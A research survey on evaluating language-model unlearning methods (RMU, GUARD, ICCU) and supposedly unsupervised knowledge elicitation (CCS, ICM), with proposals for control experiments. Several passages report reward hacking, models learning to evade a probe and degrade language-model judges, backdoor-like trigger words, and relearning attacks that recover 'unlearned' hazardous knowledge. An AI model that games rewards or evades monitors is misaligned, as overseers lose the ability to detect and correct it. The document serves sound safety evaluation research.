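| 1% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.21 |

Matching names works so well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and that name determines the label. A fine-tuning method also receives this information through the forget set. If the method does no better than a list of names, its score is not evidence that it removed any knowledge.

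Thaker and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B to answer the Harry Potter questions as if it had never known the books. This halved its familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it more. With the same prompt, the larger Llama-2-13B beat the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 did best, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of model size.

The prompt also damaged unrelated abilities. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among its four options. When the model was fine-tuned for 120 steps instead, its accuracy was still 55.7%. On TOFU, a similar prompt did not change the model's answers.

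On WMDP, fine-tuning with RMU lowered accuracy more than the filter did. The filter used Llama-2-7B to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam, and if not, instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Biology accuracy fell from 63.7% to 47.5% with the filter and to 31.2% with RMU. But RMU also lowered accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter lowered it only to 48.2%. RMU also had more supervision, since it used a collection of texts on the hazardous topics and the filter used a short instruction.

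Thaker and colleagues argue that filters are more than a sanity check. People who can reach a model only through an API see only its outputs, so a filter may be enough protection. Unlearning also cannot take back original weights that are already public. And no one had conclusively shown that fine-tuning is harder to get around than a filter.

This defence assumes that users ask ordinary questions and do not try to trick the system. Real removal would matter most when a model's weights are released after unlearning, and the defence fails there because anyone can run the model without the filter.

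### GUARD: a classifier followed by blocked words

Some unlearning methods contain a filter themselves. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add three steps:

1. A small neural network classifies the question as forget or retain.
2. For a forget question, the system finds the closest matching answer in the forget set and extracts its key phrases.
3. While the model writes, the system blocks continuations that match those phrases exactly or are close to them in meaning.

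The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the 1% version of TOFU. Word overlap measures how much of the true answer reappears in the system's answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the system with a model trained without the two authors, so a high value means the test found little difference.

| System | Word overlap on forget questions | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.985 | 0.000004 |
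| Perfect filter with a fixed reply | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
| GUARD | 0.391 | 0.165 |
| GUARD without exact matching | 0.424 | 0.054 |
| GUARD without matching by meaning | 0.497 | 0.003 |
| Trained without the two authors | 0.408 | 1 |

The classifier made no errors on the original benchmark questions, so the unmodified model answered every retain question. This is why GUARD's general usefulness score was exactly the same as the original model's, and word-blocking did not contribute to that result.

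The two ablations in the table do not test the classifier, because both keep it. The further variants also keep it, and change the choice of phrases or the search settings. These experiments show how closely the model's responses resemble those of a model that lacks the knowledge, once the classifier has flagged a question.

Comparison with a perfect filter, which Deng and colleagues included as a baseline, separates the two. The filter recognises every forget question and replies "I'm not sure". This already withholds everything, so the blocking adds only a closer resemblance to a model that never knew the authors. Such a model makes up a plausible answer that shares some words with the true one, rather than declining.

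That resemblance could be useful if a refusal would itself reveal something, but the evidence for it is limited. The 1% version has only 40 forget questions, too few to detect small differences. With the 5% version, forget quality for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.00002. GUARD also needs more supervision than the filter because it has to store the answers that are meant to be forgotten.

One further run could block words on every question, without the classifier, to show how much of the model's usefulness the classifier preserves. Another could keep the classifier but block phrases from a randomly chosen answer, as a control for the retrieval step.

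### ICCU: stronger filters and simple baselines

More recent work treats the filter as the method and compares it with simpler filters. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, group the forget samples by meaning and have a language model write a refusal rule for each group. They can then discard the samples. For each new question, a gate first measures its distance from the centres of the groups. If the question is close enough, a language model uses the nearest rules to decide whether to refuse.

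Pan and Wang adapted two baselines from Thaker and colleagues. One is a prompted filter, which asks a language model whether a question belongs to the unwanted topic, and the other is a linear classifier trained on labelled forget and retain questions. On the 10% version of TOFU, the prompted filter refused only 51% of forget questions and wrongly refused 15% of other questions. The table shows how many forget questions the other two methods refused.

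| Questions | Linear classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 92.5% |
| Paraphrased | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% |

The simple classifier did better on the original questions, and ICCU has a large lead only on the translated ones. Pan and Wang attribute this lead to the multilingual model that turns each question into numbers for the gate. If they are right, a linear classifier using the same numbers might do as well without any rules. The paper does not include this equal-label baseline.

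The gate also accounts for most of the refusals on WMDP. With Llama-3-8B, the gate alone refused at least 98% of the questions in each subject and wrongly refused 5.0% of MMLU questions. Adding the rules reduced the wrong refusals to 3.1% but let through slightly more of the hazardous questions. The rules also made the system less sensitive to the gate's threshold, so they are useful, but mainly for correcting the gate.

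The formula for a filter predicts ICCU's accuracy almost exactly. Qwen3-14B originally answered 79.6% of the biology questions correctly, and ICCU refused 96.0% of them. The expected accuracy is 0.04 × 79.6 + 0.96 × 25 = 27.2%, and Pan and Wang report 27.1%. Filtering alone can explain this score, and Pan and Wang state that the knowledge remains in the weights.

ICCU also beat RMU and four other fine-tuning methods at preserving general ability, but this comparison probably overstates its advantage. The sizes of its forget sets suggest that ICCU's WMDP rules came from the benchmark's own questions, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately trained RMU without them. In the comparison, RMU also reduced Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 26.4%, although Li and colleagues had reported a loss of only about one point on another model. Applying RMU to three subjects in succession, or tuning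 it poorly, may have caused the larger drop.

### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the weights, so nobody can simply switch it off. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

L = α_f · E‖z_f − cu‖² + α_r · E‖z_r − z_r⁰‖².

Here z_f and z_r are the model's activations at one layer on forget and retain text, and z_r⁰ is the original model's activations on the same retain text. The vector *u* is random, *c* sets its length, and the two α values weight the terms. The first term pulls the activations on every forget text towards the same meaningless point. The second term keeps the activations on retain text close to the original model's.

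All the information about the topic, whether biology or hacking, comes from the split between forget and retain data, and none comes from the vector *u*. If the forget set consisted of recipes, the same vector would make the model fail at cooking. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers related to the WMDP questions as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

CUT, Li and colleagues' earlier version of RMU, used a meaningful direction. It subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic, which they argued was more precise than using a generic direction. CUT reduced the biology accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU, which uses a random vector, reduced biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 57.1%. The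 comparison is rough because the starting scores and exact targets differ, but the random vector did nearly as well.

The random target works by disrupting the rest of the network. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* argues that the target lowers the model's confidence in each word it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

An unlearned model can also be crude in how it recognizes the topic. Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that a single word from the forget set could disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question. They compare such words to backdoor triggers and conclude that unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In this respect, RMU resembles a keyword filter that training has built into the weights. The researchers reduced the problem by adding random noise to the activations on retain text during training.

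### Replacing the random vector with a concept

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested what the target vector contributes. They trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used its direction *w* as a concept vector. During unlearning, they pushed the activations on forget text towards z_f⁰ + cw, where z_f⁰ is the original activation. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B when *w* was a random direction and when it was a refusal direction.

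| Target | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Refusal of harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random vector | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal vector | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

Both vectors produced about the same amount of unlearning, but only the refusal vector made the model refuse harmless instructions. So the side effect depended on the vector, and the forget and retain data determined what the model could no longer answer. Vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment gave similar results in two other models.

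The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas with a fixed vector it was 26.5%. This follows from the loss, because random directions average to zero, so the target that minimises the average error is z_f⁰, the model's original activation.

They also added the concept vectors when running the unmodified models. This changed the models' truthfulness but did not make them selectively unlearn anything. Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell together. This makes sense because ordinary steering affects hazardous and harmless questions equally.

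This is close to an ablation that keeps the direction and removes the labels. Dang and colleagues did not run the reverse comparison, in which a classifier would flag hazardous questions and the system would add the vector only to those. If this system matched the fine-tuned model's scores, the classifier and the vector would be enough to explain them.

Their second method, which trains the model to remove the component of its activations along a chosen direction, shows why a failed random control can mislead. In Zephyr-7B, removing a truthfulness direction reduced WMDP accuracy to 32.9%, while removing a random one left it at 50.2%. But removing a random direction barely changes the activations, as with Nadaf's control. In the sentiment experiment, removing a random direction reduced accuracy to 37.7%. The truthfulness experiment therefore does not show that unlearning needs a meaningful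 direction.

Dang and colleagues accept that both methods may only mask knowledge.

### Tests that could show real removal

Rewording the questions is an easy test, and failing it is informative. The linear classifier that missed 89% of Russian questions had learned something about the wording rather than the subject. Passing is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone, because ICCU also passes and removes nothing. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that strong scores on ordinary TOFU questions don't show that information is inaccessible under adversarial questioning, whether the unlearning uses prompts or fine-tuning.

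*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds harmless questions close to the unlearned topic. These can reveal a method that blocks too much, as RMU did with virology. But a model that has lost hazardous knowledge might also lose some neighbouring knowledge, so errors on these questions do not show whether the knowledge was removed or a broad filter is catching the questions.

A more direct test is to remove the filter. With GUARD or ICCU, this immediately restores the original model. Fine-tuned models are harder to test because any filter would be spread through the weights. *DUET* (2026), for example, trains a model to reproduce the refusals that a prompt had caused, and acknowledges that surface refusal is hard to distinguish from lost knowledge.

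The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* removed a direction that controlled refusal from a model unlearned with a variant of RMU. Refusals fell from 98% to 0% on a separate set of harmful prompts, but accuracy on WMDP's biology questions did not recover. This is good evidence that refusal was not hiding the answers in that model, though they could still be hidden in other ways, such as by the scrambled activations that RMU is designed to produce.

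Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's internal activations, using half of the WMDP questions, and tested them on the rest. After CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as evidence against superficial masking. However, CUT had updated the weights of only three layers. Later layers could still store the knowledge, but the model couldn't use it because the activations reaching those layers were scrambled.

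Shilov and colleagues also measured relearning speed, which tests this possibility because knowledge that returns quickly was probably still in the weights. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions after modest retraining, and a variant that adapts the length of the target vector regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

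A method that scores well before retraining may not do so afterward. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on the 1% version of TOFU, as judged by a language model on both forgetting and retained ability. The next best method scored 0.83. Both methods' scores fell when the researchers retrained the models on the forget set.

Retraining on the forget set would also teach a model that had never seen it, so the result needs a reference point. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the forget data. Models quickly recovered the TOFU answers after unlearning with any of three common methods, which were raising the loss on the forget set, a gentler version of this called NPO, and training the model to say "I don't know". Models unlearned with the paper's own method took longer to recover the answers, but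 not as long as the retrained model took to learn them.

Comparisons between methods should also start from the same accuracy, since a model that has forgotten less has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matches models on accuracy before retraining and measures recovery on held-out questions. Its technique, MCU, still led to lower accuracy on both datasets tested after retraining. This is better evidence of deeper removal than a low score before retraining, but it shows only that MCU improves on the method it was added to.

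Keeping data out from the start seems to work better than removing knowledge afterwards, judging by how much faster the RMU model relearned biology than the strictly filtered and SGTM models did.

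## Can a method presented as unsupervised rely on hidden supervision?

Yes, a method can train without labels and still get supervision from how researchers build its data, score its results or pretrain the model. The best-studied case is contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false. Nobody can label questions that only a superhuman model could answer, so the researchers wanted a method that needs no labels. Later audits found that most of CCS's performance did not come from its new training objective.

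### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", researchers write one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻), without recording which is true. The pairs used to compute a steering vector are similar, but researchers know which text shows the behaviour.

The texts in each pair differ most obviously in their last word, so a normalisation step removes that difference. Researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. In a simplified hypothetical case, activations would have only two dimensions, the first for the last word and the second for truth.

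| Text | Truth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | false | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | true | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and subtracting them leaves only truth. But if the right answer to both questions were "Yes", the averages would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and subtracting them would remove truth as well. The step therefore needs some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No". Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which they could do only because they had the labels.

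CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true. The loss for a pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is for consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second is for confidence, and stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two numbers gives the same loss, so CCS can divide the texts into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the test labels and reported the better score, although they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

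### The pairs or the loss?

The same paper includes two simpler methods that use the pairs without the CCS loss. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. In the two-question example, the differences within the pairs are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so PCA finds the truth direction. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets and five models.

| Method | Accuracy |
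|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, calibrated | 67.2% |
| PCA on the pair differences | 70.1% |
| Search for a direction with two clusters | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

PCA reached 98% of the accuracy of CCS. An audit in 2023 found that the two simpler methods reached 97–98% and concluded that the contrast pairs accounted for most of the accuracy. These ratios make PCA look slightly closer to CCS than it is, because guessing already gets 50%. PCA achieved 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing and 2.9 points of its 4.0-point improvement over asking the model directly, so most of the result remains without the CCS loss.

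PCA does not quite remove the idea behind the loss, though. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a pair along some direction, and normalisation has set their averages to zero, the variance of their difference is

E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The comparison shows that this particular loss was unnecessary, but taking differences within pairs already includes some of its logic.

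### Random probes

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained probes with random weights, a baseline that the original paper lacked. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy.

A random direction is as likely to point from true to false as from false to true, so without help from the test labels these probes would average 50%. Using those labels to choose the better of the two labellings raises the average to 75%. With pure guesses on 400 test questions, the same choice would raise it only to about 52%, so truth must have been easy to find in these activations. CCS still did much better, and one of its developers replied that going from 75% to 95% means a fifth as many errors. But measured against 50%, the training would appear to add 45 points instead of 20.

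Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger trained up to 20 probes in sequence, each constrained to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, accuracy fell only from 92% with the first probe to 91% with the second, and declined slightly over the rest. CCS had therefore not found a unique direction that represents the model's beliefs.

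The 20 probes could all be using the same information. When Roger removed the single direction that connects the average true text to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Twenty orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with that direction. If true and false texts form tight clusters, this much overlap may be enough to separate them.

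### Why the loss accepts any feature

CCS rests on the idea that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is

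[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.

One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it has learned only to detect animals.

The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random into film reviews, then built contrast pairs about each review's sentiment. CCS, PCA and a clustering method, applied to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. One text in each pair agrees with Alice and the other disagrees, just as one is true and the other false. The probes might only be detecting whether the same word appears twice, rather than representing her opinion.

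When the team ended each prompt with a meaningless word, either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. PCA, clustering and many of the CCS runs sorted the reviews by that word. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods detected it.

A supervised probe worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods lacked information about which feature to choose. On ordinary benchmarks, researchers provide some of that information by using questions in which truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts.

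### Do contrast pairs count as supervision?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains on pairs of contradictory answers, and writing those pairs is a form of supervision. Whoever writes them decides which two answers exclude each other and that the difference between them is what matters. This is much weaker supervision than labeling, because nobody has to know which answer is right. "Label-free" would therefore describe the training of CCS better than "unsupervised".

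Some of the models had also been trained on labels before CCS was applied. UnifiedQA was one, and the two encoder models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, had been fine-tuned on a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-J had only been trained to predict text, and on it CCS reached 61.7% and PCA 60.8%, compared with 56.0% for asking the model directly.

CCS probes transfer well between datasets, which is a good defence of the method. A probe that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger found that a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes. A quirk of one dataset would not transfer like this, so CCS finds something that the datasets share.

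It is less clear whether this shared feature is what the model believes. In one test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The team notes that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may just have been unfamiliar to the model, and CCS may not have detected knowledge behind false answers.

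### Internal coherence maximisation

More recent methods search for a good set of labels instead of a direction. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The first part of ICM's score is high when a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. The second part penalises impossible combinations of labels, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. ICM starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The model then learns from the resulting labels.

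| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per example) |

Wen and colleagues doubted their results because they were so close to those from training on true labels. They reran ICM on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

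Perhaps any labels of that accuracy would have worked. To check, the team randomly perturbed labels to match the accuracy of ICM's exactly, then used both sets as examples in prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better, so it matters which labels are wrong as well as how many. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends this control to predicting the views of different personas, making the labels less coherent while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point. This kind of control is a good test of coherence, but it does not show that ICM's elaborate search is necessary, because a simpler method might produce labels that are just as coherent.

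### Random labels and a leak

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested several simpler methods, the simplest of which was to put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and true labels raised it to 68%. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a point of the result with true labels. The examples probably helped by showing the model what the task was and how to answer.

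The team then fed the model's own predictions back as examples and made them logically consistent. This recovered 83–100% of the gap without ICM's search. The search may still improve the labels, but the benchmarks leave little room for it to.

Part of the original gap came from a formatting problem. The prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random labels. On a fourth task, guessing the gender of a blog's author, the team measured about 75% accuracy without examples, compared with the 65% or so that Wen and colleagues had reported. Accuracy with true labels was 78%, so an unsupervised method could add only about three points.

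Shrivastava and colleagues also found label leakage in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. Six answers to a question can normally be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but this rule leaves only two. If the model recognises one obviously false answer, the correct labels for the other five follow from the rule. Removing the labels from the data file would not remove this information if the groups of answers stayed in it. But the leak probably explains only part of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the consistency rule.

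ICM was hard to reproduce. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would avoid the collapse, but finding the peak requires labels, so this fix would be another source of supervision.

The near-match with true labels also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the sets from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points. Their simple unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell almost to chance. They did not test ICM at this size.

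### When truth is not the most prominent feature

The benchmarks may also have been easy because they lacked a distraction as salient as Alice's opinion. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and prompting methods on harder datasets. They left out ICM but included reusing the model's predictions, which takes less compute. When they added a character's agreement with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

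In another dataset, politicians' statements had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better. Only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this. Naming correctness in the prompt was not enough supervision to make the other methods use it.

Unbalanced data also hurt performance, though not always as the two-question example predicts. When every mathematics solution in the training set was correct, CCS and PCA did worse, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised the team. In a test on computer commands, 99% or all of the training examples were safe. No method trained on them reached an AUROC above 0.75, where AUROC is the chance of ranking a random safe example above a random malicious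 one. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures could go unnoticed in real use. Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has labels, and without labels nobody can check which feature the method has found.

### Pretraining leakage

ICM cannot find a preference that the model has no reason to connect with the task. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. When it succeeds, the model has already learned the concept in pretraining, and people wrote much of that training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes methods like ICM as unsupervised in themselves but semi-supervised as part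 of the full training pipeline.

The same issue arises in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced an experimental analogy for humans supervising a superhuman AI. A small model labels some data, and a larger pretrained model trained on these imperfect labels often becomes more accurate than the small one. But the larger model's pretraining data may include examples of people doing similar tasks well, which the paper calls pretraining leakage. A future model's superhuman knowledge could be harder to draw out, because no human text would demonstrate it.

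The paper includes a small test without this problem. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures to train a probe on DINO, an image model pretrained without labels, and the probe became more accurate than AlexNet. This is evidence that weak-to-strong generalization does not need labelled demonstrations in pretraining. However, people had collected DINO's training pictures by category, so DINO had benefited from the kind of human selection that Lao describes in computer vision.

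For ICM, Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data. They argue that contamination is unlikely, partly because without examples the models did little better than guessing. This is weak evidence, because random labels and a corrected prompt were enough to raise accuracy considerably, so the models evidently knew more than their first answers showed. The Claude experiment is stronger evidence because its training examples were not in the pretraining data, although the model could have learned from similar ones.

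*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo to examine how much pretraining contributes. Early checkpoints did not surpass their weak supervisors, but later ones did, after a fairly sudden transition.

Their mathematical model suggests why. The correct label depends on one direction v* in a space of *d* dimensions, and a randomly initialised model starts with a cosine similarity to v* of about 1/√d, or 0.01 if *d* is 10,000. For the hard functions they study, training cannot amplify a signal this small, even with perfect labels. Pretraining instead starts the model along *v*, the direction in which the data vary most. If *v* is close enough to v*, training on weak labels can move the model closer to v*.

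This shows that pretraining can be essential, but it doesn't show whether pretraining helps through leakage. The two directions could be close because the concept appears throughout ordinary text, or because the text contained many solved examples of the task. Pythia's and OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could remove the solved examples, pretrain again and see whether the transition still occurs.

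## What experiment separates a mechanism from its labels?

The experiment should compare the full method with a simpler one that uses the same labels, and with a copy of the full method that uses meaningless labels. If the simpler method does as well, the labels are enough to produce the result. If the copy does as well, the full method does not need the information in its labels. These comparisons can mislead when there are too few training runs, or when the supposedly meaningless labels still carry information.

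### Where the labels enter

A team can start by listing every step at which information about the unwanted behaviour might influence the result:

- the training signal, including rewards, penalties and rules about which parameters a sample may update
- the choice of data, prompts and practice tasks
- the making of the component itself, such as the text pairs behind a steering vector
- tuning, such as the choice of a layer, a learning rate or a detector threshold
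- the choice of which checkpoint or run to report

Some of these routes are easy to miss. In GRAFT, for example, the flags also change the average that sets the advantages. Ward and colleagues mention that this can keep the model from learning from an honest solution. If the detector flags the other three answers in a group of four, the average covers only the honest one, so its advantage is zero.

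The next step is to count the labels each method uses, including those used for tuning. A detector that reads every answer in a run of 200 steps with 256 answers each supplies 51,200 labels, while a steering vector made from 20 pairs of texts needs 40. A team that tries 20 settings and checks 500 labelled answers for each has used 10,000 labels, even if the final run uses none.

The point in training at which a method needs its labels also matters. *Countdown-Code* compares a filter that removes hacks from the fine-tuning data once, before reinforcement learning, with penalties that depend on recognising hacks throughout training. All the interventions it tested brought hacking below 20%, but only the filter and the penalties preserved performance on the intended task.

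### The arms

| Arm | What the team does | What it means if this arm matches the full method |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | leaves the data and rewards alone | the unwanted behaviour never took hold in these runs |
| Equal-label filter | drops the flagged samples | keeping those samples out of training is enough |
| Equal-label penalty | lowers the reward of flagged samples | discouraging them is enough |
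| Mechanism removed | keeps the labels, extra parameters and settings, but switches off the component | the rest of the recipe is enough |
| Shuffled flags | moves the same number of flags to random samples | treating that many samples differently is enough |
| Placebo ingredient | swaps in an unrelated vector, prompt or adapter | almost any ingredient of that kind is enough |
| Perfect labels | gives the full method the true labels | the detector's errors did not limit the result |

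GRAFT's unrouted run is close to the "mechanism removed" arm, but it removed the flags along with the routing. A cleaner version would keep both adapters and the final deletion, and use the flags to filter.

As hacking spreads, a detector flags more answers, so the team should shuffle flags within each training step. If the shuffled run hacks more than the real one, its detector will also flag more, and the two runs will no longer flag the same share of answers. The team can avoid this by copying each step's flag rate from a run with real flags. Wong and colleagues simulated a detector with 50% accuracy, whose flags carry no information. It is not a matched placebo, because it flags half of all answers, far more than a good detector would when hacks are rare.

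If the team shuffles flags only among answers to the same problem, the flags still carry information about which problems lead to hacking. Shuffling across problems removes that information. Even then, if 80% of all answers are already hacks, about 80% of randomly flagged answers will be hacks, so the forget part may learn to hack anyway. The comparison is most informative when training starts from a model that rarely hacks.

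Every arm should get the same amount of tuning, and the team should report performance on the intended task next to the hacking rate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in short pilot runs of one method, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues made a probe's penalty very large and proportional to its score, in 40% of runs the model ended up giving only incorrect answers as it learned to evade the probe.

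The team also needs a way to measure hacking that the model has not learned to fool. Running the real tests provides one, but a second detector may not. In Wong and colleagues' first three runs against a language-model judge, that judge lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, and three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34.

### Control tasks

Testing a method on meaningless labels comes partly from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. High accuracy might mean that ELMo represents grammar, or only that the probe has learned the task from its labels. To find out, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them.

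| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the linear one is much better evidence about ELMo. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compare, since linear probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second but 5.4 points less selective.

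The random tags give the probe a pattern to learn because each word keeps its tag, whereas nothing connects the answers marked by shuffled flags. A stricter placebo for gradient routing would therefore flag something learnable but irrelevant at the same rate, such as answers that contain a certain harmless phrase. If deleting the forget part then reduced hacking as much as it did with the real flags, the reduction would not depend on marking hacks.

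Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task for every word it has seen, which makes the task rather unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the language model's weights were random. The trained activations must therefore have helped with the control task too, so the control score does not measure only the probe's capacity.

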